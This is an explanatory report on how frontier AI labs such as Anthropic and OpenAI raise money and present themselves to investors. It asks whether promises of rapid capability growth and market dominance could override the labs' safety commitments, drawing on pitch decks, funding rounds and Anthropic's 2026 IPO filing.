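# AI labs' promises to investors and their safety commitments

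## How AI labs raise money and what they have promised about safety

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Training takes enormous computing power, and the labs have turned to investors to pay for it. By November 2026, investors valued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, at more than $1 trillion each. To raise money on that scale, a lab has to tell people how capable its systems will become, how soon, and how much of the economy they could serve.

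The same companies have made safety commitments, which are public promises to pause, slow down, hold back a model or publish findings under stated conditions. A pause may mean that a lab stops training, releasing or selling a model. The difference is important because a lab that stops training can still sell its existing models. The managers who make these commitments also make the promises to investors, and they may at some point be unable to keep both. The question is whether what a lab has told its investors would then limit what it can do for safety.

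### From a private round to a listing

Under US law, a company may sell shares only if it registers the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, or qualifies for an exemption, as the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* explains. In a private funding round, which relies on an exemption, the company sells new shares to a limited group of investors at a negotiated price. Companies usually name these rounds with letters in alphabetical order. Anthropic (2026) announced on May 28 that it had raised $65 billion in its Series H, led by four investment firms, at a "post-money" valuation of $965 billion. Post-money means the valuation includes the new cash, so the buyers received a little under 7% of the company.

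Before they commit, investors normally see a pitch deck, the slides in which a company makes its case. Decks are confidential, and outsiders know them mainly through leaks and press reports, so there is less evidence on private rounds than on public offerings. The presentations used in the two are related, though. SEC rules let a company sound out large investors before it offers shares to the public, and the law firm Pillsbury notes in *SEC Adopts Rule 163B Permitting All Issuers to Test the Waters* that slides from those early meetings often become the starting point for the later, official presentation.

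Some investors want more than a return on their shares. Strategic investors also do business with the lab, often by supplying computing. Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner, put $5 billion into its Series H. Anthropic had recently signed an agreement for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon. Part of an investment like this can return to the investor as payment for computing. OpenAI has similar ties. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) lists Microsoft as an investor in at least four of OpenAI's earlier rounds, and the chipmaker Nvidia and Amazon among the backers of its $122 billion round of March 2026. At Anthropic, strategic partners are the main holders of a class of stock that carries almost no votes, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Any influence they have over Anthropic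 probably comes more from contracts than from shareholder votes.

Employees also own shares, and in an employee share sale they sell some of them to outside investors while the company is still private. The money goes to the employees, not the company. They have to arrange the sale with the company or through a marketplace such as Nasdaq Private Market. Some Anthropic employees had already sold shares this way before the company listed, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. These sales matter for safety because the people who would have to carry out a pause may own shares that a pause would make less valuable.

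To sell shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), a company registers them with the SEC, typically on a Form S-1. The S-1 contains the prospectus, which describes the business and its finances and warns investors of things that could harm the company, known as risk factors. Under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*, a company can first submit a confidential draft, which the SEC will review privately on condition that the company publishes the filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Submitting a draft commits the company to very little. When Anthropic submitted one on June 1, it had not set a price or a number of shares, and it described the step as giving it "the option to go public" (Anthropic, 2026). *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its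 own confidential filing on June 8. OpenAI has since put off its listing to 2027. Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26.

The next step is the roadshow, in which managers present the company to large investors and the banks collect orders. Pricing typically follows within two weeks of the roadshow's start, according to freewritings.law's *What's the Deal?* (2022). Anthropic's roadshow included a video in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the benefits and risks of AI. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that investors ordered close to seven times the shares on offer. On November 18 the company set the price at $83, above its range of $70 to $78, and raised the number of shares from 825 million to 980 million. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reported both changes.

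Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO in history, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Not all of that went to the company, because its seven co-founders had offered 23.6 million of their own shares, worth nearly $2 billion at the IPO price, and a company receives nothing when existing holders sell. But strategic partners agreed to buy a further $26 billion of stock at the same price in a separate private sale. The shares closed the first day at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

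### How large the sums have become

Anthropic was valued at about $4 billion in 2023 and, according to *Anthropic Raises $65B Series H, Valuation Reaches $965B*, at around $18 billion in early 2024. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* that the Series H put Anthropic's valuation above that of OpenAI, which investors had valued at $852 billion two months earlier. OpenAI began another round in November. It had received $11 billion by November 6 and $15 billion by November 12, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

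| Date | Lab | Event | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic | Private funding | About $4 billion | Press reports of the time |
| Early 2024 | Anthropic | Private funding | Around $18 billion | *Anthropic Raises $65B Series H, Valuation Reaches $965B* |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Series G | $380 billion | Nolan |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion round | $852 billion | Deutscher; Nolan |
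| May 28, 2026 | Anthropic | Series H, $65 billion | $965 billion | Anthropic |
| June 1, 2026 | Anthropic | Confidential draft S-1 | None set | Anthropic |
| June 8, 2026 | OpenAI | Announcement of confidential S-1 | None set | Bonifacic |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | $15 billion so far in a new round | $1.25 trillion | 24/7 Wall St. |
| November 19, 2026 | Anthropic | Listing at $83 a share, $81.3 billion raised | About $1.5 trillion | Euronews; Krudy |

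A company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. In Anthropic's Series H, a group of investors paid $65 billion for shares at a price that valued the whole company at $965 billion. Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had just passed $47 billion in May 2026, so the valuation was about twenty times its yearly sales. That price makes sense only to someone who expects the business to become far larger.

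### Four kinds of safety commitment

The strictest promise is to pause training, which means stopping work on a more capable model until some condition is met. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023 in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on the safeguards it requires as its models grow more capable. It promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models, but has since changed that commitment. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to the policy is its Preparedness Framework, its published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding on safeguards.

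A lab can also promise to slow down, though such promises tend to depend on what other labs do. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read Anthropic's whole filing and concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but will adopt the rest of an approach called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does.

A lab holds back a release when it has built a model but keeps it from most or all customers. Anthropic did this in spring 2026 with Mythos, a model skilled at finding weaknesses in software and combining them into attacks. It gave access to a select group and said it would not release the model more widely until it had better safeguards against misuse. Nolan reported that on the day the company announced the $965 billion valuation, it also said it expected to offer models of this class to all customers "in the coming weeks."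 The safeguards may have been ready by then, so the timing is not evidence that the money hastened the release.

The fourth kind is a promise to share findings about risk with other labs, governments or the public. In July 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and five other companies promised the White House that they would share information on managing AI risks with one another, governments, civil society and academics.

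Keeping these promises affects a lab's business in different ways. If it holds back a finished model, it loses sales at once. If it pauses training, it keeps its current sales but suffers later, when a competitor has the better model. Publishing a finding may have almost no financial effect, or it may frighten customers and investors during a funding round. So pressure from investors probably doesn't affect all four promises equally. Most of the commitments also let the lab judge whether the condition for acting has been met, so a commitment can fail without anyone openly breaking it if the lab decides that the danger has not yet reached the level that requires action.

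### The argument that money overrides the commitments

In numbered form, the argument runs:

1. Labs raise capital by promising fast capability growth and a dominant position.
2. Those promises keep their force after the money arrives, through law, contract, cash needs or control.
3. Keeping a safety commitment would sometimes mean breaking them.
4. Nothing inside the lab reliably withstands that force.
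5. So the commitments give way.

Anthropic's prospectus is useful evidence on the first premise because it is a formal document rather than a leaked slide. As Mowshowitz reads it, the business plan centers on what Anthropic calls "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that builds their successors.

Much of the argument depends on the second premise. Companies often miss forecasts, and investors know that an ambitious pitch may not come true. For the pitch to bind a lab years later, something has to enforce it. Shareholders might sue over a misleading statement. A contract might oblige the lab to pay for computing whether or not it trains anything. A lab that spends more than it earns will need to raise another round, and will have to show investors progress to get it. People with enough votes might also replace managers who choose to stop. The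 computing contracts are large. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for future computing capacity at roughly $800 billion, and Deutscher cites a report of more than $665 billion in chip and data center commitments at OpenAI.

The word "sometimes" matters in the third premise. A three-week release delay may disappoint nobody, but a year without training would disrupt almost any plan that investors have funded. The argument requires conflicts in only some cases, but these must include those where a pause would matter most for safety.

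Anthropic has built structures meant to make the fourth premise false. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, so outside shareholders cannot outvote them, but this does not stop the founders themselves from abandoning a safety commitment. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust.

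The conclusion needs all four premises, so a critic has to refute only one. It also describes a tendency, so a single costly promise that a lab kept would not refute it. A single dropped promise would not prove it either, because labs have other reasons to drop promises.

Competition between labs could have the same effect even if no investors were involved, since a lab that pauses while others continue falls behind and may make nobody safer. Governments may press a lab to keep going, for example because officials want its models for defence or fear that another country will get ahead. Or the lab's leaders may have decided that a danger was smaller than they had feared or that a pause would do less good than they had hoped.

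Competition is the hardest of these to separate from investors' influence, because a lab that promises investors a dominant position is also promising to beat its rivals. Mowshowitz finds the two linked in Anthropic's filing, where the company warns that it will lose to competitors if it fails to close the loop. Comparing labs helps somewhat, since Google, for instance, trains frontier models and faces the same rivals, but is a large listed company that doesn't depend on private funding rounds for its AI work.

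### The case that capital helps safety

Many people who work at these labs would reject this whole argument. They think research on the dangers of the most capable models requires access to those models, which only a lab that can pay for the computing will have. For example, Anthropic built Mythos before attackers had a similar tool, so it could let selected organisations use the model to find and patch weaknesses in their own software. A lab at the frontier also has influence that an outsider lacks, because customers and governments listen to it and competitors may copy its safety practices. A lab that stopped in 2023 because it lacked money would have no frontier model to withhold today.

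Anthropic made a version of this argument when it announced its Series H. It listed safety and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) first among the uses of the money, ahead of more computing and new products. The announcement includes no breakdown of the $65 billion, so it is weak evidence of how much safety research the round paid for.

Capital might also make a pause easier to afford. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its S-1 and still had $131 billion on hand, with positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. A company in that position can pay its staff without having to please investors next month. But the cash covers only about a sixth of Anthropic's roughly $800 billion in compute commitments, and the company is counting on future sales for much of the rest. As a lab grows richer, its safety commitments should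 hold up better if the labs' defenders are right, and weaken if the argument from investor pressure is right.

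## What labs have told investors about capability, timing and market dominance

Labs' "promises" to investors of fast capability growth and a dominant position can be very different kinds of statement. A lab may forecast, for instance, that its sales will reach a certain figure in 2028. It may describe an ambition, such as curing diseases, without a date or number to check later. It may present a spending plan that lists which model or data center the round will pay for. Or it may sign a contractual promise, which the other side can ask a court to enforce. A lab can miss a forecast, give up an ambition or change its spending plan without breaching any contract.

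The table lists the main statements by date. Several are known only through leaks or unnamed sources. Journalists tend to quote the most dramatic lines from a leaked pitch deck, so the published excerpts probably make the labs look bolder than the full documents would.

| Date | Lab | What it told investors | Audience | How it became public | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | Returns have a cap, and the mission comes before profit | Private investors | OpenAI published the terms | Contractual promise |
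| 2022 (doubtful) | Anthropic | Safety and the team are the selling points | Private investors | Newsletter that names no source | Ambition |
| Early 2023 | Anthropic | Leaders of 2025/26 will be out of reach | Series C investors | Leak to TechCrunch | Forecast and plan for the money |
| May 2024 | xAI | A giant computing cluster by fall 2025 | Private investors | Press report on a presentation | Plan for the money |
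| 2024 | Safe Superintelligence | One product, and no short-term commercial pressure | Private investors and the public | Its website and an interview | Ambition and plan for the money |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | More than $280 billion in revenue in 2030 | Private investors | Press report, unnamed source | Forecast |
| May 2026 | SpaceX, owner of xAI | A $28.5 trillion market | Buyers in its IPO | Public filing | Ambition |
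| August 2026 | Anthropic | A market of more than $30 trillion | Buyers in its IPO | Press report, unnamed sources | Ambition |
| October and November 2026 | Anthropic | AI will do the research that builds its successors | Buyers in its IPO | S-1 and an amendment | Plan and forecast |

### Anthropic's early pitch decks

Anthropic's oldest known pitch deck, if it is genuine, contained few claims about capability. Dominguez (2026), in *Anthropic's 2022 Pitch Deck Just Leaked*, offered newsletter subscribers ten slides that Anthropic supposedly showed investors before its $580 million Series B. According to the newsletter, the founders "led with safety, not capability" when the company had 100 employees, no revenue and 2,500 businesses on a waiting list.

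The slides are too uncertain to show what Anthropic was telling investors in 2022. Dominguez does not say where they came from, and the dates don't fit. The newsletter dates the deck to late 2022, but Anthropic announced its Series B in April of that year. Dominguez also writes that Claude did not exist yet, although Anthropic says it trained the first version in spring 2022. The newsletter reports a 76-fold rise to the $380 billion valuation of February 2026, which implies a starting valuation of $5 billion, closer to Anthropic's valuation in 2023. The slides may well be real and belong to a later round.

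There is much better evidence for the 2023 deck. TechCrunch obtained it along with other company documents and reported on them in April 2023, while Anthropic was raising its Series C, which closed at $450 million the following month. According to Slashdot's summary, *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, Anthropic wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and enter more than a dozen major industries. It planned to build a model with the working name "Claude-Next", ten times more capable than the most powerful AI at the time, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months.

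Nobody can check "ten times more capable", because capability has no agreed unit. Anthropic also gave investors a figure that is easier to test, estimating that training the model would take on the order of 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. That is about 30 times what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month before the leak, took about 2 × 10^25. By that estimate, Anthropic was asking for money to match OpenAI's computing power, although TechCrunch described the planned model as several orders of magnitude beyond the biggest in existence.

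Anthropic secured more funding than the deck had planned for. Amazon alone had committed $8 billion by November 2024, well within the deck's two-year period. So the deck is a fair guide to what Anthropic intended to do.

In the best-known passage of its pitch, Anthropic told investors that models of this kind "could begin to automate large portions of the economy" and that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." The only hedges are "could" in the first claim and "we believe" before the second.

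### Was Anthropic promising to win?

The forecast caused a dispute because many people in AI safety thought Anthropic had said it would not push the frontier forward. In an essay on its approach to safety, published in March 2023, a month before the leak, Anthropic said it generally did not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." Some people remembered stronger private assurances. According to an account that circulated online in 2024, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, recalled Dario Amodei saying that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. That account is secondhand, and Anthropic never published a promise in those words.

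The private assurance and the deck can both be literally true, because the assurance, as Moskovitz recalls it, was about launching models and the deck is about training them. A company could train one of the best models, study it, and release it only after a competitor had put out something as good. It is harder to see how such a company would repay investors who had given it billions of dollars. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and published test results that put it ahead of GPT-4. Critics said the company had broken its word, and others answered that a small lead over a year-old model was hardly a meaningful advance.

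Much of the argument about the deck was over the word "anyone". Some readers took it to mean newcomers. On that reading, Anthropic could have planned to keep pace with OpenAI, or stay slightly behind it, while the cost of training shut out start-ups such as France's Mistral. That plan would fit the assurance about launches. Other readers thought "anyone" obviously included OpenAI, since a company asking investors for this much money would hardly tell them it planned to come second.

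The wording favors a reading between the two. Anthropic wrote of "companies" in the plural, so it expected a leading group and did not say that it would lead alone. But any company that fell out of that group, whether a start-up, OpenAI or Anthropic itself, would be unable to return. On that reading, Anthropic told investors that a frontier lab must keep training through 2025 and 2026, but did not promise to beat OpenAI. For the question of whether a lab could pause, the need to keep training matters more than who "anyone" was.

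As of late 2026, the forecast looks wrong. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and an OpenAI model second, with Google also competing at the frontier. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model with freely downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Kimi's developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was founded in the same spring that the deck leaked, so its progress counts against the forecast even if "anyone" meant only newcomers.

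Anthropic could reply that the "subsequent cycles" have barely begun. The leading labs may also be further ahead than their released models suggest. If AI systems start to speed up their own development, a lead of a few months could become permanent. The forecast has held up better in business terms, because few companies can now match the leaders' spending on computing.

If the forecast was wrong, a lab that had paused training for some months in 2025 could probably have caught up, and pausing was less dangerous to the business than Anthropic had told its investors. But if managers believed the forecast at the time, they would still have acted on it. Managers also have a separate reason to keep training when rivals are only three months behind, because a lab can lose its lead in even a short pause.

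### The $30 trillion market

Three years later, on August 25, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic was likely to tell IPO investors its total addressable market was above $30 trillion. A total addressable market is the yearly revenue a company says would exist if it served every possible customer. Anthropic counted all the work that AI models could do, including human labor as well as spending on software. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate* that this is about equal to the entire output of the US economy.

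Other companies have made claims of this kind before going public. *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026) traces them back to 2019, when Uber claimed a $6 trillion market by counting the value of every mile travelled by private car and public transport. WeWork, an office-rental company, cited a $3 trillion market in an offering it later abandoned. Anthropic's figure is more than twelve times the combined 2025 revenue of the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares, which was $2.4 trillion.

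An estimate of a market's size doesn't show how much of that market a company expects to win. Anthropic reportedly hopes for close to $200 billion in yearly sales by the end of the decade, which would be about two-thirds of 1% of $30 trillion. The $30 trillion estimate is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic has promised anyone a dominant position. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the investment firm Backed VC, told Nolan that professional investors would read the estimate as a kind of mission statement and build their own models of the company's cash flow. He thought small investors were more likely to take it at face value. Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called it "nonsense" meant to extract money from the unwitting.

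The estimate counts workers' whole salaries as potential revenue, which assumes that Anthropic's models will do most kinds of work from start to finish. Office software, by contrast, makes an accountant faster, and a company can charge for part of the time saved. The models of August 2026 could do some tasks from start to finish but not others, so an investor who believed the figure was paying partly for models that Anthropic had yet to train. *Anthropic prepares IPO pitch centered on a $30 trillion AI market* (Chang, 2026) reported that Anthropic would use the number to justify both a high valuation and continued heavy spending on infrastructure. That spending is committed through long computing contracts, which are much harder to reverse than an estimate.

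Serious investors seem to have looked at nearer dates. According to *Anthropic抛出30万亿美元TAM“超级叙事”，携“火箭式增长”冲刺2万亿美元IPO* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, the banks handling the IPO priced Anthropic on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028. Bankers had done the same with the chipmaker Cerebras, and for SpaceX they looked as far ahead as 2029. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $67 billion. To meet the forecast, the company would have to nearly triple its sales in two years.

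Anthropic's latest revenue forecast for 2028 is more plausible than it sounds, given its recent growth. 金融界 puts the company's run-rate revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $60 billion in July 2026. In November 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had projected as much as $70 billion of revenue for 2028. Nine months later, the forecast for that year had almost tripled. A forecast that changes this fast does not formally bind a company, but each increase raises the share price that new investors pay, and they would lose more if a long pause in training slowed sales.

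### The plan to close the loop

Anthropic first addressed the general public as investors in the S-1 it published on October 26, 2026. The filing's claims about science are large and carefully worded. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes a passage about AI speeding up medicine and "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia", including cancer and Alzheimer's. The passage opens with "we believe" and gives no dates. Anthropic also told investors that Claude had already discovered a molecular machine, but wrote only that this "might have the potential" to become a biotechnology tool. Because these are ambitions, nobody could show that Anthropic had broken a promise if progress in biology took twice as long as the company hopes.

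The plan to close the loop through recursive self-improvement is more specific, and the reason given for it is competition. The warning that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals comes from Mowshowitz's summary, which is blunter than companies usually are in a filing.

A week later, Anthropic also addressed timing in an amended filing of November 2. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, translates passages from the filing. Anthropic warned that using AI in its own research could make models improve faster than it can develop and test safeguards for them. It disclosed that it had previously failed to notice promptly when its research sped up sharply, and that this could happen again. It also said it might soon reach the point that its Responsible Scaling Policy defines as a dramatic acceleration of progress driven by AI.

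Anthropic hedged that forecast, which rests on internal measurements and the company's expectations for its next generation of models. It had concluded that no existing model had crossed the line, though it was still evaluating the underlying data. It also told investors that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely on its own without effective human oversight, even if that became technically possible, and that it was considering changing the policy to keep people in control of the work.

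凤凰网 points out that a prospectus is partly an advertisement, and that the possibility of Anthropic's next model improving itself is exciting to people deciding whether to buy shares. That suspicion is slightly weakened because the statement appears among the risk factors, where lawyers want a company to admit whatever could go wrong. Anthropic had also been telling the public much the same thing. In early June, days after it submitted its draft S-1, it published a warning that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", as Fortune (2026) reported. So investors did not get a more optimistic timetable than the public did.

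Of all that Anthropic has told investors, its plan to have AI build better AI bears most directly on a pause. The $30 trillion figure could still hold after a year without a new model, but the plan could not continue because it consists of training new models. The milestone that Anthropic expects to strengthen its business is also one that its safety policy treats as a danger. When it arrives, managers will have a commercial reason to speed up and a safety reason to slow down, both based on the same measurements.

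Anthropic can close the loop and keep its safeguards if people can supervise the automated research without slowing it much. If careful oversight takes away most of the speed, the company will have to disappoint either its investors or the people who relied on its policy. The amended filing warns investors of the danger, so Anthropic could slow down and say, with some justification, that it had told them it might.

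### OpenAI, from donations to revenue targets

OpenAI promised little in its first pitch to investors. In March 2019 OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, set up a company that could take outside investment and published the main terms. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so $10 million could return no more than $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The investment documents advised investors to view the money "in the spirit of a donation".

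OpenAI's 2019 investors and its employees signed agreements that put the company's duty to its charter first, even if this cost them some or all of their stake. In the charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. In this case the contract protected a safety commitment, because investors had agreed in writing that OpenAI might one day stop competing at their expense.

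Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at a public event in May 2019 that the lab had "no idea" how it might one day make money. He said it had made investors a "soft promise" to build a generally intelligent system and then ask that system how to earn them a return. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI two months later.

By 2024 OpenAI was giving investors ordinary business forecasts. In September of that year The New York Times reported, citing documents it had seen, that the company expected revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2029. Its 2025 revenue was about $13 billion. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect more than $280 billion of revenue in 2030 and about $600 billion of spending on computing by then. Months earlier Altman had spoken publicly of $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments over about eight years. The two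 spending figures cover different periods, so the change is smaller than it looks, but CNBC's source described it as a reset. Investors put $122 billion into the company in March 2026. Evidently a lab can lower one of its targets without losing investors, at least while its revenue is growing.

Profit was a long way off in these plans. Fortune's profile of Dario Amodei cited forecasts that Anthropic would break even in 2028, two years before OpenAI. "Business should care about bringing in cash, not setting cash on fire, right?" Amodei told the magazine. Anthropic then reported an adjusted operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter of 2026, well ahead of its forecast, though one profitable quarter doesn't amount to breaking even over a year. OpenAI's forecast implied that it would need outside funding until about 2030. A pause in training could be most dangerous for such a lab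 just before a funding round, when it has to show new investors what it achieved with the money from the last one.

OpenAI has also tried to keep investors from backing its competitors. When it raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that it had asked investors not to fund five rivals, including Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Altman later denied under oath that there had been a general ban. OpenAI had told investors with continuing access to its confidential information that they would lose that access if they took an active stake in a competitor, which Altman called standard practice.

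This is better evidence of a wish for dominance than any market estimate, because it concerns what competitors could do. It doesn't seem to have worked. Dominguez lists Microsoft, Nvidia and the venture capital firm Sequoia among Anthropic's backers, and all three have also invested in OpenAI. An investor with shares in several labs has less reason to care which of them wins. It might even tolerate a pause at one lab if customers moved to another in its portfolio, though an industry-wide pause would hurt all of its holdings.

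### Safe Superintelligence and xAI

Safe Superintelligence shows that a lab can raise money without a product. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two others in June 2024. They announced that its only product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, and wrote that their business model left safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". That September, when the company had just raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion, co-founder Daniel Gross told Reuters that it wanted investors who would support a couple of years of research before it brought anything to market. By April 2025, still without a product, it had raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion.

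A lab that has promised no revenue can delay a release without missing a sales target. But the founders said they would advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, so a long pause in training would still have contradicted what they told investors. Sutskever said in a podcast interview in November 2025 that the company might release something earlier than planned, partly because it is useful for the world to see powerful AI.

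xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, made a more conventional pitch. When it raised $6 billion in May 2024, it said it would spend the money on bringing its first products to market, building infrastructure and speeding up research. The Information reported in the same month that Musk had told investors about a planned supercomputer, at least four times the size of the largest existing clusters of AI chips, which Musk wanted to have running by fall 2025. xAI had 100,000 Nvidia chips working at its site in Memphis by September 2024, a year early. Musk's pitch was mostly about hardware and said little that would stop the company from holding back a finished model. It did commit xAI to a pace of building that made sense only if training continued.

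In February 2026 xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the combined value at $1.25 trillion. When SpaceX filed to go public in May, it claimed the largest market any company had ever been able to pursue, estimated at $28.5 trillion, and 金融界 reports that it attributed most of this to AI. Dina observes that SpaceX's share price had fallen by late August despite the estimate.

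The labs that told investors to expect large revenues have raised far more than Safe Superintelligence, which didn't. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, roughly a fiftieth of what Anthropic had raised by the time of its S-1. Some of that gap comes from age and size, since a company with products has more to spend money on. The gap still suggests that a lab can find investors who accept a slow and uncertain return, as OpenAI did in 2019, but perhaps not enough to pay for frontier training in 2026.

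## How safety is presented to investors

A lab that needs more money than patient investors can supply has to explain its safety work to people who mainly want a return. It can present safety as a reason to buy the shares, because business customers prefer a supplier they trust, or as a cost, because a careful lab sometimes delays a product or turns a customer away. It can also warn that its technology may do harm that the company would have to pay for. Anthropic does all three in its S-1 of October 26, 2026.

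### Safety as a reason to buy

Investors see safety mentioned on the cover page, where Anthropic describes its legal form as "consistent with our commitment to" AI safety. Its executives have long argued that safety and sales go together. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told WIRED in December 2025 that no customer asks for a less safe product, and compared publishing a model's flaws to a carmaker publishing its crash tests.

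The argument suits the way Anthropic sells. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that many of the company's customers pay by use and make no multiyear commitment, and that the five largest supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Customers like these can cut their spending quickly if a model leaks their data or damages their systems. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that any safety controversy, "whether actual or perceived", could significantly damage its business.

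"Safety" can mean several things in a lab's pitch to investors. A bank that buys Claude wants to know whether it keeps data private, invents figures or ignores instructions. The bank has much less reason to ask whether the next model could help someone build a biological weapon, because most of that harm would fall on other people. So a lab can earn customers' trust on everyday problems without having done much about catastrophic risks, which are the main subject of its promises to pause or hold back a model.

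### Safety as a cost

Anthropic tells investors that it has asked for rules that would hold back its own business. Lansing quotes the company as saying that the regulation it supports could "affect how and when we develop or release new models". Industry-wide rules would delay its competitors too, but Anthropic admits that some measures it favors could slow its growth relative to theirs.

In another passage, Anthropic warns that it could be less able to deploy its most capable models if it can't manage the risks of using Claude to help build its successors, since a flaw in one version could carry over into the next. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, mocks the warning as weasel wording. Anthropic does present an unreleased model here as a business setback rather than a choice, even though it had deliberately withheld Mythos from general release a few months earlier.

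Anthropic would also lose revenue by enforcing its own rules. According to Fried, 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. On third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, that share would be roughly $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion. Some outside experts think much of this was distillation, in which a developer queries a model a huge number of times to train its own. Anthropic has commercial reasons to stop distillation anyway, so not all of the lost revenue would be a cost of safety.

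The most visible setback so far has come from a dispute with the US government. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warns the fight could harm its reputation however it ends, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

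In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic warns investors of further "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its positions on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It lists investigations, selectively applied rules, and worse treatment in government contracting and staff visa decisions. The company also says it expects to keep supporting political groups and speaking out.

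Openness about risk may also cost a lab money, which gives it a reason to publish less. Anthropic says that regulators have used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny, or for stricter requirements than "less transparent competitors" face. It also warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", which Chakravorti (2026) highlights in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*.

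### Safety as a danger to disclose

The risk factors fill about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, by Nolan's count. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Quantinuum is the fairer comparison because Meta went public in 2012, as Facebook, and companies have lengthened these sections since then. Long passages on ordinary matters, such as computing costs, make up much of Anthropic's section.

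The best-known warning in Anthropic's SEC filing is that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The full sentence, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), is heavily hedged. In it, Anthropic reports "concerns" raised by people inside and outside the company about systems that someone might build or run without appropriate safeguards, rather than making its own forecast. The company adds that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them before. It also says that its most capable models could already give meaningful help to someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons.

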